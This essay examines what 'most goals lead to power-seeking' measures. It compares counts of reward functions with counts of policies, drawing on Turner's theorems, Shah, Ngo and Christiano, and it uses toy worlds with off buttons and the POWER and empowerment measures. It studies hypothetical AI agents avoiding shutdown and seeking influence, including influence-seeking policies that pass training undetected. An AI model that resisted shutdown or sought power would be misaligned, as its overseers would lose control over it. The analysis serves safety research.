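# Counting Policies or Counting Utility Functions: What "Most Goals Lead to Power-Seeking" Measures

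## What is being counted when someone says "most goals"?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Someone who hopes to cure a disease and someone who hopes to win an election can both use money, allies and good health. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the claim supports a worry that advanced systems might act at people's expense. If nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep control of its situation, then people could expect that behaviour without knowing which goal the system has.

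Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He also noted that an agent may have no room to expand if it arrives after competitors have secured everything within reach. Nor do convergent reasons make an agent's particular actions easy to predict, since a very intelligent agent may find routes that would not occur to us.

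"A wide range" of goals could still be a minority of them, just as a wide range of foods contain nuts although most foods do not. Shortly before the formal statement, Bostrom uses a stronger phrase, "almost any final goal", but he does not explain how to count goals for either phrase.

It also combines two different claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others. A count of goals bears directly on the first claim, but assessing the second also requires an account of which agents will exist.

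### The basic terms

The video game Pac-Man, in which the player steers through a maze, eats what lies there and avoids ghosts, will serve for the examples.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every history it might encounter. "Flee from any ghost within three squares, otherwise take the shortest way to the cherry" is a policy if it also includes a rule for breaking ties. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, it might assign 10 to finishing with the cherry, 5 to finishing with an apple and 0 to death.

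Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Goals in this field usually take the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The agent collects that number for every step it spends in the state. For example, a reward function could give one point for each step on which Pac-Man is alive. The utility of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. A policy is *optimal* for a given utility function if no other policy has higher expected utility. With a utility of 10 for the cherry, any policy that is certain to finish with the cherry is optimal.

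The last term is *measure*, a rule that gives each set of policies or goals a share of the total. For a fair die, the measure of each face is one sixth. Loading the die changes the measure but leaves the faces the same.

### The theorem of 2021

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of a claim that Bostrom had argued for informally. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, an agent that fully observes them, and policies that depend only on the current state.

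In one of their examples, the agent can go left into a small room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has two places where the agent may end up. On the right, it can settle in either place or alternate between them. On the left, there is one place where it cannot stay. The right room therefore has a counterpart for everything the left room offers, and it offers something extra.

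Swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts turns any reward function that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each left-favouring function has its own right-favouring partner. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the right as favour the left, and some right-favouring functions have no left-favouring partner because of the extra option. This argument holds however much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

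A separate result covers shutdown, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown offers one place to end up and the rooms offer several, so under most reward functions the agent does better by staying out of the shutdown state.

In these results, the "power" of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions, leaving out the reward for the starting state itself. The action that leads to more power is not always the most likely to be optimal, because power depends on how much reward an agent could get on average, not on how often an option is the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in a small environment with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Going north leads to the state with more power, but going north-east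 is optimal with probability two thirds.

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* covers optimal policies, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. The paper describes as a conjecture the further claim that optimal policies would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. A year later, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality but kept much the same way of counting. They derived similar tendencies for a broader class of decision procedures, including some that learn.

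### "Most" needs a set and a measure

With finitely many things of equal standing, "most" means more than half of them, which can be checked by counting. Counting doesn't work for reward functions, because even a world of two states has infinitely many, since each state can receive any number. The share of an infinite set that has some property depends on the measure, meaning how the members are weighted. Take squares with sides of up to two metres. If every length has equal weight, half of the squares have sides under one metre. If every area has equal weight, only a quarter do, because the areas run up to four square metres and a one-metre square covers one. "Most squares are small" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the measure.

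The 2021 theorem sorts reward functions into families, called orbits, instead of measuring the whole set at once. Each orbit contains all the reward functions produced by assigning one list of rewards to the states in every possible order. "Most" reward functions favour an option over its rival if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the option as strictly favour the rival.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the method with a reduced Pac-Man that has three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so most of the assignments make staying alive the better choice. The same is true for any three distinct utilities.

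Each member of a family counts once, which is already a choice of measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some members might be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they point out that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function, so the one they end up with isn't chosen at random.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proposes a more general definition, on which most final goals favour something if an agent with a randomly generated utility function would be more likely than not to pursue it. He sets three conditions for "randomly generated". Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged. No region of possible utility functions may have probability zero. Complete indifference, with the same utility for every outcome, must have probability zero, because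 such an agent has in effect no goals.

A convergence claim then has to hold under every measure that meets the conditions, and some claims do. For example, if one option keeps open every prospect that another offers and adds at least one more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. Tarsney concedes that real choices are seldom like this, since most actions close off something that an alternative would have left open.

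His conditions express ignorance about an agent's goals. Formalising that ignorance is reasonable, but ignorance is not evidence about which goals developers will produce.

The choice of set matters as much as the measure. In the Pac-Man example, suppose that someone splits death into two outcomes, dying while facing left and dying while facing right. Two of the four outcomes are now deaths, so a death ranks highest in half of all the orderings instead of a third, although only the description of the game has changed. Thorstad uses the same principle when he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

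Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. Either the danger has an easy remedy, which is to offer agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states amount to much the same thing, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The second seems to me the stronger point. It does not refute the theorem, which is correct for a given set of states, but the theorem does not show that an agent would care about the differences between those states.

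### What a goal can be about

So far, an outcome has meant a state of the world or the end of a game. An outcome can also be an entire history, which changes the set of goals being counted.

Suppose a caretaker heats a hall on the morning of a concert, using a thermometer and a heater with an "up" button. A *state-based* utility function depends only on which states occur. If it gives one point for every hour the hall is at twenty degrees, two mornings with the same number of warm hours score the same. An *observation-history* utility function depends on the whole sequence of the agent's observations, which here are the thermometer readings. It could score a morning on which the readings climbed steadily higher than one on which they rose, fell and rose again, even if both had the same number of warm hours. An *action-observation-history* utility function can also depend on the caretaker's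 actions. Once the heater is at full power, pressing the button again doesn't change any reading, but this kind of function can still score the morning with the extra press higher.

If the observations reveal the full state of the world, each kind can express every goal the previous one can, and more. The extra goals are ones people rarely have in mind when they picture an agent with an aim. The 2021 theorem concerns rewards on states, while Tarsney's framework allows any utility function over final outcomes and does not specify what counts as an outcome. A result about "most goals" in one set of goals may not hold for another.

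### Goals or ways of behaving

All of these counts are of goals, whereas an agent's behavior is its policy. Each goal determines which policies are optimal for it, but goals and policies do not match one to one.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, and each minute it either stays or crosses to the other room. A state-based reward function assigns a number to each room, so there are infinitely many such functions. A policy that depends only on the current room assigns one action to each room. There are four such policies: settle in the kitchen, settle in the hall, always stay put, and always cross.

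If the kitchen gives more reward than the other room, the optimal policy is to settle in the kitchen, whether it gives slightly more or a thousand times more (assuming the robot gives the future some weight). Infinitely many goals share this one optimal policy. Always crossing between the rooms and always staying put are optimal only when both rooms give exactly the same reward, and then all four policies are equally good. No reward function on states makes either of these two policies uniquely optimal. Turner and colleagues observe the same of alternating between the two places in their right-hand room.

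The correspondence changes again when utility is defined over whole histories. Such a utility function can reward pacing for its own sake, and every behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind. The set of policies also grows, because the robot's next move may now depend on everything that has happened so far.

There are therefore two ways to measure how common power-seeking is. One is to draw a goal at random, find a policy that is optimal for it and see what that policy does. The other is to draw a policy directly, on the grounds that training produces policies and any harm would come from them. In the house with two rooms, the first method would almost never yield the pacing robot, unless the distribution over goals gave special weight to exact ties. The second would yield it one time in four if all policies were equally likely. The dispute is over whether "most" should refer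 to possible goals or possible policies.

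## Why would anyone count policies instead?

The proposal to count policies grew out of a doubt about utility functions. Much writing on AI risk treats a very capable system as an *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest utility on average, given its beliefs. The usual support for this is a family of *coherence arguments*, which rest on the fact that conflicting preferences can lead an agent to accept trades that leave it worse off for certain. Someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea ends up with the tea she started with and three pennies fewer. A superintelligent agent would presumably notice such losses and avoid them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, including one that rules out such cycles,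 acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. If most utility functions favour gaining power, these arguments seem to imply that a superintelligent agent will probably seek it.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, disputed the middle of this chain of reasoning. He granted that a superintelligent agent would look to people like an expected utility maximiser, but argued that they could infer nothing from this about what it will do, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

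### A robot that only twitches

The proof constructs a utility function for any given policy. It sets U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 point at every step, and no other policy can get more. Because the function depends on the actions themselves, it is an action-observation-history utility function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. The recipe produces a function that gives a point for each twitch, so a robot that stopped to fetch a tool would miss a point for every step it spent doing so. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser. No one can exploit it with a series of trades either, since it is hard to see it as having preferences at all.

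The recipe may fail if a run can end early. Suppose the robot's battery holds enough charge for three twitches and there is a socket within reach. Twitching until the battery dies earns three points, while plugging in for a minute and then twitching ten times earns ten. Securing a power supply therefore scores higher, as instrumental convergence would predict. Shah acknowledged in a comment that he had been assuming runs never end. A variant of the recipe avoids the problem by scoring whole histories. The history that the policy actually produces (three twitches, then a flat battery) gets 1 and every other history gets 0, so plugging in scores nothing. If chance plays a part, every history that the policy could produce gets 1, so the policy is still certain of the top score.

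Shah's robot just twitches. As Ronny Fernandez explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), it isn't trying to make twitching likely or to twitch for as long as possible. Shah agrees that a robot with either of those aims could be dangerous.

Shah's recipe ranks the chosen policy above any policy that would lead to a different history, so it does not rely on indifference between outcomes. Turner accepts that such a function always exists. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that humanity trivially maximises an objective that gives 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did and 0 otherwise, though he didn't think this was a good way to describe people.

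### What follows from the construction, and what does not

So calling an agent a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour. Predicting that it will seek power requires a further assumption about what its utility depends on. Shah later illustrated this with a thought experiment about a universe without chance, in which an AI system can foresee every result of its actions. Anyone who fears the system in our world should fear it there as well. But without gambles, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require little more than that the system's choices form a consistent order, so that if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. It would be very strange if such consistency were enough to predict a takeover.

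The same gap appears in the common warning that a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the mistake would cause only minor harm. The warning is convincing when the mistake concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions that can be wrong in that way are a very specific subset of all possible utility functions, and they already describe agents with goals in the ordinary sense.

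This argument does not show that advanced AI will be harmless or will lack goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But he argues that these are claims about people and how they build things, which no theorem about rational choice can establish. He also expects an agent that maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent. In later comments he wrote that progress in reinforcement learning had made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, although he did not think it was clear that such training leads to them.

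Shah doubts that intelligence itself brings goals with it. An agent might know how the world will develop and how to change it but never act on that knowledge, because the part that predicts has no effect on the part that chooses actions. Such an agent would be useless but possible, and the objection that nobody would want one is again a claim about the people who build agents.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence still pushes agents towards goals, even if it does not logically require them. Shah answered that the argument works well enough for an agent that already cares about things, provided those things are probably simple, but he thought this version assumes goal-directedness in its premises. Fernandez accepted the logic but disputed its importance, arguing that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed to an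 observer who finds it *useful* to model the agent as a utility maximiser. This seems to capture what is odd about the twitching robot. One must already know everything the robot will do to write down its utility function, so the function doesn't help predict its behaviour.

Once utility can depend on whole histories, every behaviour is optimal for some utility function, so requiring an agent to be optimal for something no longer rules out any behaviour. If power-seeking is common, that must then come from how the possibilities are weighted. One could assign the weights to utility functions, but this raises the question of why not assign them to the behaviours directly.

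### A simple program with a complicated goal

Richard Ngo had heard people say that "most" utility functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief notes with discussion, he countered this claim with an intuition about an agent that takes some of its actions at random.

As Ngo put it, arbitrarily simple agents can require arbitrarily complex utility functions, depending on how long they run. Suppose a robot sweeps a floor, but in one minute out of ten it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right. The coin toss adds perhaps one line to its program. Now suppose we watch the robot for a thousand minutes and look for a utility function that makes everything it did the best choice. A function that rewards only a clean floor fits until the first toss that sends the robot back over a patch it has just swept. To fit the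 whole record, the function has to favour the actual result of each of about a hundred tosses, which takes about a hundred binary digits. After ten thousand minutes it takes about a thousand, although the program hasn't grown.

One critic objected that randomness is complicated by definition. Ngo replied that a coin toss is easy to specify, as a function that returns "true" half the time, even though a long record of tosses is not. A commenter then conceded that an agent with a short random-number generator inside it would not have a utility function with the usual instrumental goals. Ngo had expected people to describe his agent as maximising a simple function under the constraint that some share of its actions are random. That description is sensible enough, but the utility function in it no longer accounts for all of the agent's behaviour.

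Another suggestion was to let the utility function see where each action came from. If every random action is labeled "random", a very simple function can count the labels. Ngo answered that other agents might obey moral rules or choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and each would need its own labels. The labels would eventually have to describe every procedure an agent might be running. At that point, he thought it better to admit that utility functions had failed as an abstraction and to reason about the procedures themselves, which he called cognitive algorithms.

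A cognitive algorithm is not quite a policy, because two programs can produce exactly the same behaviour, one by calculating and the other by looking up answers in a table. A simple game has far more possible programs than possible policies, so a count of programs would give extra weight to any policy that many programs produce. The post *Against Instrumental Convergence* also concerns minds rather than bare behaviours, and claims that most possible minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense. Like a count of policies, these proposals do not begin by sampling a goal.

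In the thread, Turner defended a narrower claim about reward functions. Reward usually adds up over time and depends on what the agent observes, so the same source can provide reward repeatedly, which gives the agent reason to keep itself safe and go on collecting. Utility functions over whole histories need not have this structure, and Turner shared Ngo's intuition that drawing them uniformly might not lead to instrumental convergence. The two were therefore closer on the literal claim about "most utility functions" than they appeared to be, though Ngo doubted that reward functions were the right things to draw from.

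### Optimal policies and trained ones

Ngo also argued that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. His example was a human being, whose optimal policy for reproductive fitness would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. A person with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Knowing about this optimal policy doesn't help us predict what actual people do. We can also make good predictions without knowing the optimum. Ngo knew almost nothing about the best possible way to play the strategy game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

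Turner replied that developers often use learning algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He argued that if a system would be dangerous at the optimum, anyone who expects it to be safe before then should have a strong explanation. He admitted that the proofs he knew covered only "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every situation and which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo added that almost none of the interesting results carry over to systems that use approximation instead of a table, such as neural networks. He also thought the optimal table was a misleading picture of intelligence because it is closer to a cheat sheet than to skill.

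Turner's better argument was that one can often rule out some actions by a clever agent without predicting which one it will take, even if the agent is not optimal. He did not know how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game against him, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if staying on would help a system achieve more under most goals, and people can see this, then a reasonably intelligent system should be able to see it too. Turner also defended the optimal case as a simplified problem to solve first. Ngo replied that some simplifications mislead the people who study them, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful.

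The Kasparov argument works for Kasparov because he is trying to win. Whether a trained system is trying to achieve anything comparable is part of the dispute. Ngo pointed out that the goals agents might learn are very different from the reward functions people might train them on. Perhaps neural networks easily become agents that follow rules, and only with great difficulty become agents that plan for outcomes. If so, training on almost any reward function would produce agents that score well and have no convergent instrumental goals. Ngo offered this as a hypothetical, and it is not evidence that training works that way. But it shows why someone might want to begin with behaviour. Two systems can earn the same reward in training and behave quite differently afterwards, and counting reward functions cannot distinguish them.

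Turner later wrote in a note added to the discussion that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made Turner's own work much less impactful. He still thought people could learn something interesting from the power-seeking theorems about utility functions that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but he no longer thought the theorems were about the policies that are optimal for a reward function.

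This is a large concession about the theorems but a limited one about counting. Turner did not accept that power-seeking is rare, or that every policy deserves equal weight. Instead of applying the theorems to the reward functions developers write, he applied them to the goals a trained system might contain. Counting goals could still be informative about such a system if the system contains a goal and plans with it.

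### A count of policies that favours the worry

So far, the people who wanted to start from behaviour have also doubted instrumental convergence, but one view does not require the other. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) used a claim about possible policies to explain why machine learning might produce systems that seek influence. He preferred the word "influence" to "power", and he counted control of the military as a form of it.

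Christiano describes training as a search for policies that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well enough, any influence-seeking ones will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. These policies then cannot be distinguished by score from those that pursue the intended goal, so the result depends heavily on how common influence-seeking is among the candidates. Christiano suggests it might be more common than pursuit of the intended goal among "possible cognitive policies", because "a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking behavior", while the intended goal is a narrower target.

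Christiano put this forward tentatively, as one reason to be scared, and did not specify a measure. He also reasons from goals, inferring that many policies would seek influence because many different goals would favour it. That inference is safe only if most of the policies in question have goals and no goal corresponds to far more policies than another. The possible policies also include those of twitching robots and coin-tossing sweepers. Christiano can exclude these because he is talking about policies that understand the world and score well, but his claim then covers a much smaller set than all possible policies.

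A commenter on the post pointed to an AI system trained on a boat-racing game, which collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. If wanting power-ups led to influence-seeking, the commenter argued, the boat should have raced properly so that people would trust it and leave the game running. Christiano replied that he worried more about influence-seeking emerging inside a system through selection, helped by chance, than about someone specifying a goal for which influence happened to be useful. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, compared this to evolution. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they spread unless someone weeds them out, and living things are good at surviving for the same reason. On this view, influence-seeking policies could start out rare and still become common.

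### Does the twitching robot belong in the count?

The main reply to counting behaviours came from another participant in Ngo's thread, who argued that people worry about utility maximisers because such agents predict what each action would lead to and choose the one whose results they judge best. The twitching robot doesn't do this, and neither does a simple bot or a system that only imitates. A count that includes them may be accurate, but it doesn't address the worry about capable AI. Similarly, the share of legal chess moves that are blunders is a poor guide to how often a grandmaster blunders.

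The participant also explained that the two sides were talking past each other because "utility maximiser" has two senses. In the first, one starts with a simple utility function and asks what behaviour follows from it. This picks out a class of agents perhaps so narrow that no physical agent fully belongs to it. In the second, one starts with a behaviour and asks which utility function would fit it, and Shah showed that every agent then counts as a utility maximiser. The mistake is to use the second sense to argue that advanced AI must be a utility maximiser and the first to argue that utility maximisers are dangerous. The participant agreed with Ngo that this bait-and-switch sometimes happens. Ngo accepted that the agents to worry about are those that choose actions for their consequences, but insisted that people should say so instead of reasoning about utility functions in general.

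This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. If the claim is that agents who choose by consequences tend to seek power, then a billion twitching robots are not counterexamples. The claim then covers only AI systems that choose in this way, rather than AI systems in general, and someone still has to show that training will produce them.

The boundary is also hard to draw. The participant considered a bot that never does anything on a list of sins. A utility function that subtracts points for each sin can describe this bot in one line, but a function that refers only to consequences can describe it only with great difficulty. The participant therefore preferred to reserve the term for functions of consequences, which leaves the bot outside the class. But a developer might well want to build something like it, and it could be far more capable than a robot that twitches.

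A system that can plan does not necessarily seek power. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which compares routes by their results and finds good ones without trying to acquire anything. A critic answered that it works only inside a model its makers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and discover that gaining power is useful. Perhaps it would, but its actions might not depend on that discovery, just as an adviser can know that a bribe would work and never offer one. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), Ngo distinguished policies that go straight from a situation to an action, which he called following heuristics, from policies that represent possible outcomes and evaluate them to choose an action. He added that, in general, little is known about how policies trained by reinforcement learning use their internal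 representations to choose what to do.

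## If every policy counts equally, is power-seeking common or rare?

If every possible policy has the same weight, we can calculate the share of policies that keep power. The two worlds below are invented examples, and their figures are arithmetic, not findings from the literature. For now, "keeping power" just means staying switched on, since an agent that is off can't do anything afterwards.

World A lasts three steps, and the agent has two buttons. At the first step, one button switches the agent off for good and the other leaves it on. At the second and third steps, the buttons set a light to 0 or 1 if the agent is on and do nothing if it is off. A policy names a button for every possible sequence of earlier presses. There is one such sequence at the first step (no presses yet), two at the second and four at the third. A policy therefore makes seven choices between two buttons, so there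 are 2^7 = 128 policies. Only the first choice determines whether the agent stays on, so 64 of the 128 policies leave it on.

World B lasts 20 steps and has four buttons at each. One switches the agent off for good, and the others turn a light red, green or blue. There are about 367 billion possible histories, which makes for too many policies to list, but we can calculate the share that never switch the agent off without listing them. Running a policy involves only 20 of those histories, one per step, and the policy is equally likely to choose any of the four buttons after each. The chance of avoiding the off button is therefore 0.75 at each step and 0.75^20 over all 20, which is about 0.3%, or one policy in 315. On average a policy lasts about three steps.

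A count of goals comes out very differently in these worlds, since most goals about complete runs favour staying on in both.

### Keeping power by luck

Staying on in World B takes 20 correct choices, and a randomly drawn policy makes each of them only by luck. Safer buttons would only delay failure. If 99 out of every 100 buttons were harmless, 82% of policies would last 20 steps, but only about one in 23,000 would last a thousand. Much of what people call power needs this kind of upkeep. A company that stops paying its staff or renewing its leases soon loses its position, however strong it was at the start.

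By the same arithmetic, power-seeking can also be common. Suppose we replace the fourth button in World B, which switches the agent off, with one that opens a one-way door into a workshop full of tools, where no one can switch the agent off. Then 99.7% of policies lead to the workshop. Power can also be common because it is hard to lose. If the off button works only when the agent presses it three times in a row, the agent is still on after 20 steps under about 80% of policies.

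World A is a mild case of this, because the only dangerous choice comes at the start. Another is the moment in Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example when going left means death and other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most policies would survive that moment because most directions are safe. But the ghosts keep coming, and a policy that picks directions without regard to them has to happen on a safe one again at the next corner.

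A uniform count therefore measures where an agent ends up if it chooses its actions at random. The share of policies that end up in a situation depends on how easy it is to enter and how hard it is to leave, not on how much the agent can do there. The same share of policies ends up in the workshop as in the off state, even though the agent can do a great deal in the workshop and nothing in the off state.

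### One world, several descriptions

The 0.3% figure also depends on how one describes World B. In each row below, the same things can happen to the agent and its light.

| How World B is described or counted | Share that stays on to the end |
|---|---|
| One off button and three colour buttons | 0.3% |
| Two off buttons that do the same thing | 0.004% |
| A hundred identical buttons for each colour | 94% |
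| Policies that respond only to the current light, not to the history | 45% |
| Each complete run counted once, however many policies produce it | 67% |
| Each final state counted once | 75% |

The second and third rows come from duplicated actions. If an engineer wires a second off button to the same circuit, nothing new can happen, but two of the five buttons at every step are now off buttons, instead of one of four. Similarly, in World A, a second "stay on" button at the first step raises the share from a half to two thirds, and a second off button lowers it to a third. There is rarely a natural way to list real actions. A robot arm can press a button in countless slightly different ways, and a chatbot can turn down a request in thousands of wordings. Anyone counting policies must first decide which of these are separate actions.

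Goals defined over states avoid this sensitivity to the list of actions. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and a reward function on states gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. Adding a duplicate button therefore doesn't change the share of reward functions that favour staying on. But a count of goals is sensitive to the list of outcomes. For example, splitting Pac-Man's death into two outcomes changed how many goals favoured survival.

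The obvious fix is to count duplicates as one, but this requires first choosing what the agent senses. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) suggests, for a different purpose, that actions with the same effect on an agent's sensors may be seen as "just one logical action". In its example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if the agent also feels which hand is moving.

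They also apply the idea to whole sequences of actions, which changes the count much more. World B has about 3.5 billion runs in which the agent stays on and 1.7 billion in which it switches off at some point, so if each run counts once, the agent stays on in two thirds of them. The quarter of all policies that press "off" at the first step all produce the same run, because the agent does nothing after that. If the sensor shows only the final state, there are four possibilities (red, green, blue and off), and the agent is on in three of them. World A has five complete runs, and the agent stays on in four. These figures, though, count things that can happen rather than ways of behaving.

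The fourth row needs no merging. The 2021 theorem uses policies that depend only on the current state. If the light starts dark, an agent that is on can be in four states: dark, red, green and blue. With four buttons to choose from in each state, there are 256 such policies, and 114 of them never press "off". A policy that presses green when the light is red and red when it is green will alternate between them forever, so only two or three of its choices have to avoid "off". The policies behind the 0.3% can respond to red differently at every step, so every step is another chance to press "off".

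I think this is the most important of the variations, because it concerns the agent as well as how policies are counted. An agent that treats similar situations alike can keep its power for a long time with a few good habits, but one bad habit will make it lose that power early. A uniform count over history-dependent policies gives almost no weight to agents with any habits.

### When is a policy power-seeking?

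Staying on is a rough stand-in for power. An agent might stay on in a locked room, or it might let people switch it off after giving a copy of itself control of a factory. Sorting policies properly requires a definition of power.

Turner and colleagues turn their average over reward functions into an exact quantity, POWER, written in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. Let R be a reward function, s a state, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. Let V(s, R) be the highest expected total reward an agent starting in s can get, with later rewards weighted in this way. Then

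POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, R) − R(s)],

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. R(s) comes off because the agent can't affect it, and the factor in front turns a total over time into a figure per step.

Suppose World B had no time limit and each state's reward were an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that is off receives the off state's reward for ever, and that reward averages 1/2. An agent that is on can settle on any of the three colours or switch off, whichever has the highest reward, and the best of four draws averages 4/5. Switching off therefore lowers POWER by 0.3.

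In this framework, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares actions, so applying it to whole policies requires an extra rule. Without one, it is unclear how to classify a policy in World B that keeps its POWER for 19 steps by choosing colours and then loses it by switching off at the last step. The classification also depends on how ties are treated. On AXRP, Turner mentioned worlds shaped like a regular tree, in which the agent always moves forward and every move closes off some options. If all the branches are alike, no action leads to more POWER than any other. Every policy then seeks power at every step if "at least as much" is enough, and no policy ever does if the definition requires strictly more.

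A more serious difficulty for anyone counting policies is that POWER depends on a distribution over reward functions, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the distribution is certain to pick the reward function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. The right-hand room in their example then has no POWER, even though it has more options, because the agent can't reach shutdown from there. They deal with this by counting rearrangements, which is again a count over goals. So someone who counts policies to avoid weighting goals still weights them when using POWER to decide which policies seek power.

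POWER also assumes that an agent follows the best possible policy, even if the agent could never find it. There is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, as Turner and colleagues note, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Their example is an agent with an astronomical number of actions. Half of them lead left, to a place with two easily reached destinations. The other half lead right, to a place with three destinations, but two of these can be reached only by one particular action each. Going right leads to more POWER, and half of all policies go right, but almost all of those end at the one destination that is easy to reach.

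The paper's remedy is to measure power by how well the agent would do with the policies it would actually come up with. If it knows nothing and acts at random, it gets the average reward, which is 1/2 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Once it has found the three easy destinations, it can expect 3/4, and once it knows all five, it can expect 5/6. Until it learns about the two hidden actions, going left gives it more power in this adjusted sense. Whether a move seeks power therefore depends on what the agent knows as well as where the move leads. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers agents whose policies are slightly worse than optimal.

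### Power without goals

A definition of power that leaves goals out would suit a count of policies better. Tarsney provides one by comparing the prospects that two options keep open, where a prospect assigns a probability to each outcome. In a looser version, the more powerful option only has to match the other's prospects after some relabelling of the outcomes. Both versions leave many pairs of situations unranked.

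He also proves that no complete ranking can both avoid assumptions about goals and predict what agents with random goals will choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. The first ability rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second raises one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first, because it avoids that outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, because its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which ability is more useful therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent would be happy with.

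This result is less of a problem for someone who counts policies, because they don't have to predict what random goals would choose. They can sort policies with any reasonable ranking, even one that doesn't match what most goals favour. The best-known candidate is *empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues' measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), motivates the measure by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

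An agent's n-step empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its sensor reading after n actions could provide about which actions it took. This amount depends partly on how often the agent uses each sequence of actions, so empowerment uses the mix of sequences that makes it largest. In symbols, it is the maximum of I(A; S), where A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is the mutual information, the average amount of information that one provides about the other.

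In a world without chance, Salge and colleagues explain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. An agent that is on in World B can produce four final readings, so its empowerment is log2(4) = 2 bits. Once it is off, only one reading is possible and its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. A second off button adds no new reading, so it doesn't change the agent's empowerment. But it still changes how many policies press "off", so measuring empowerment doesn't fix the policy count itself.

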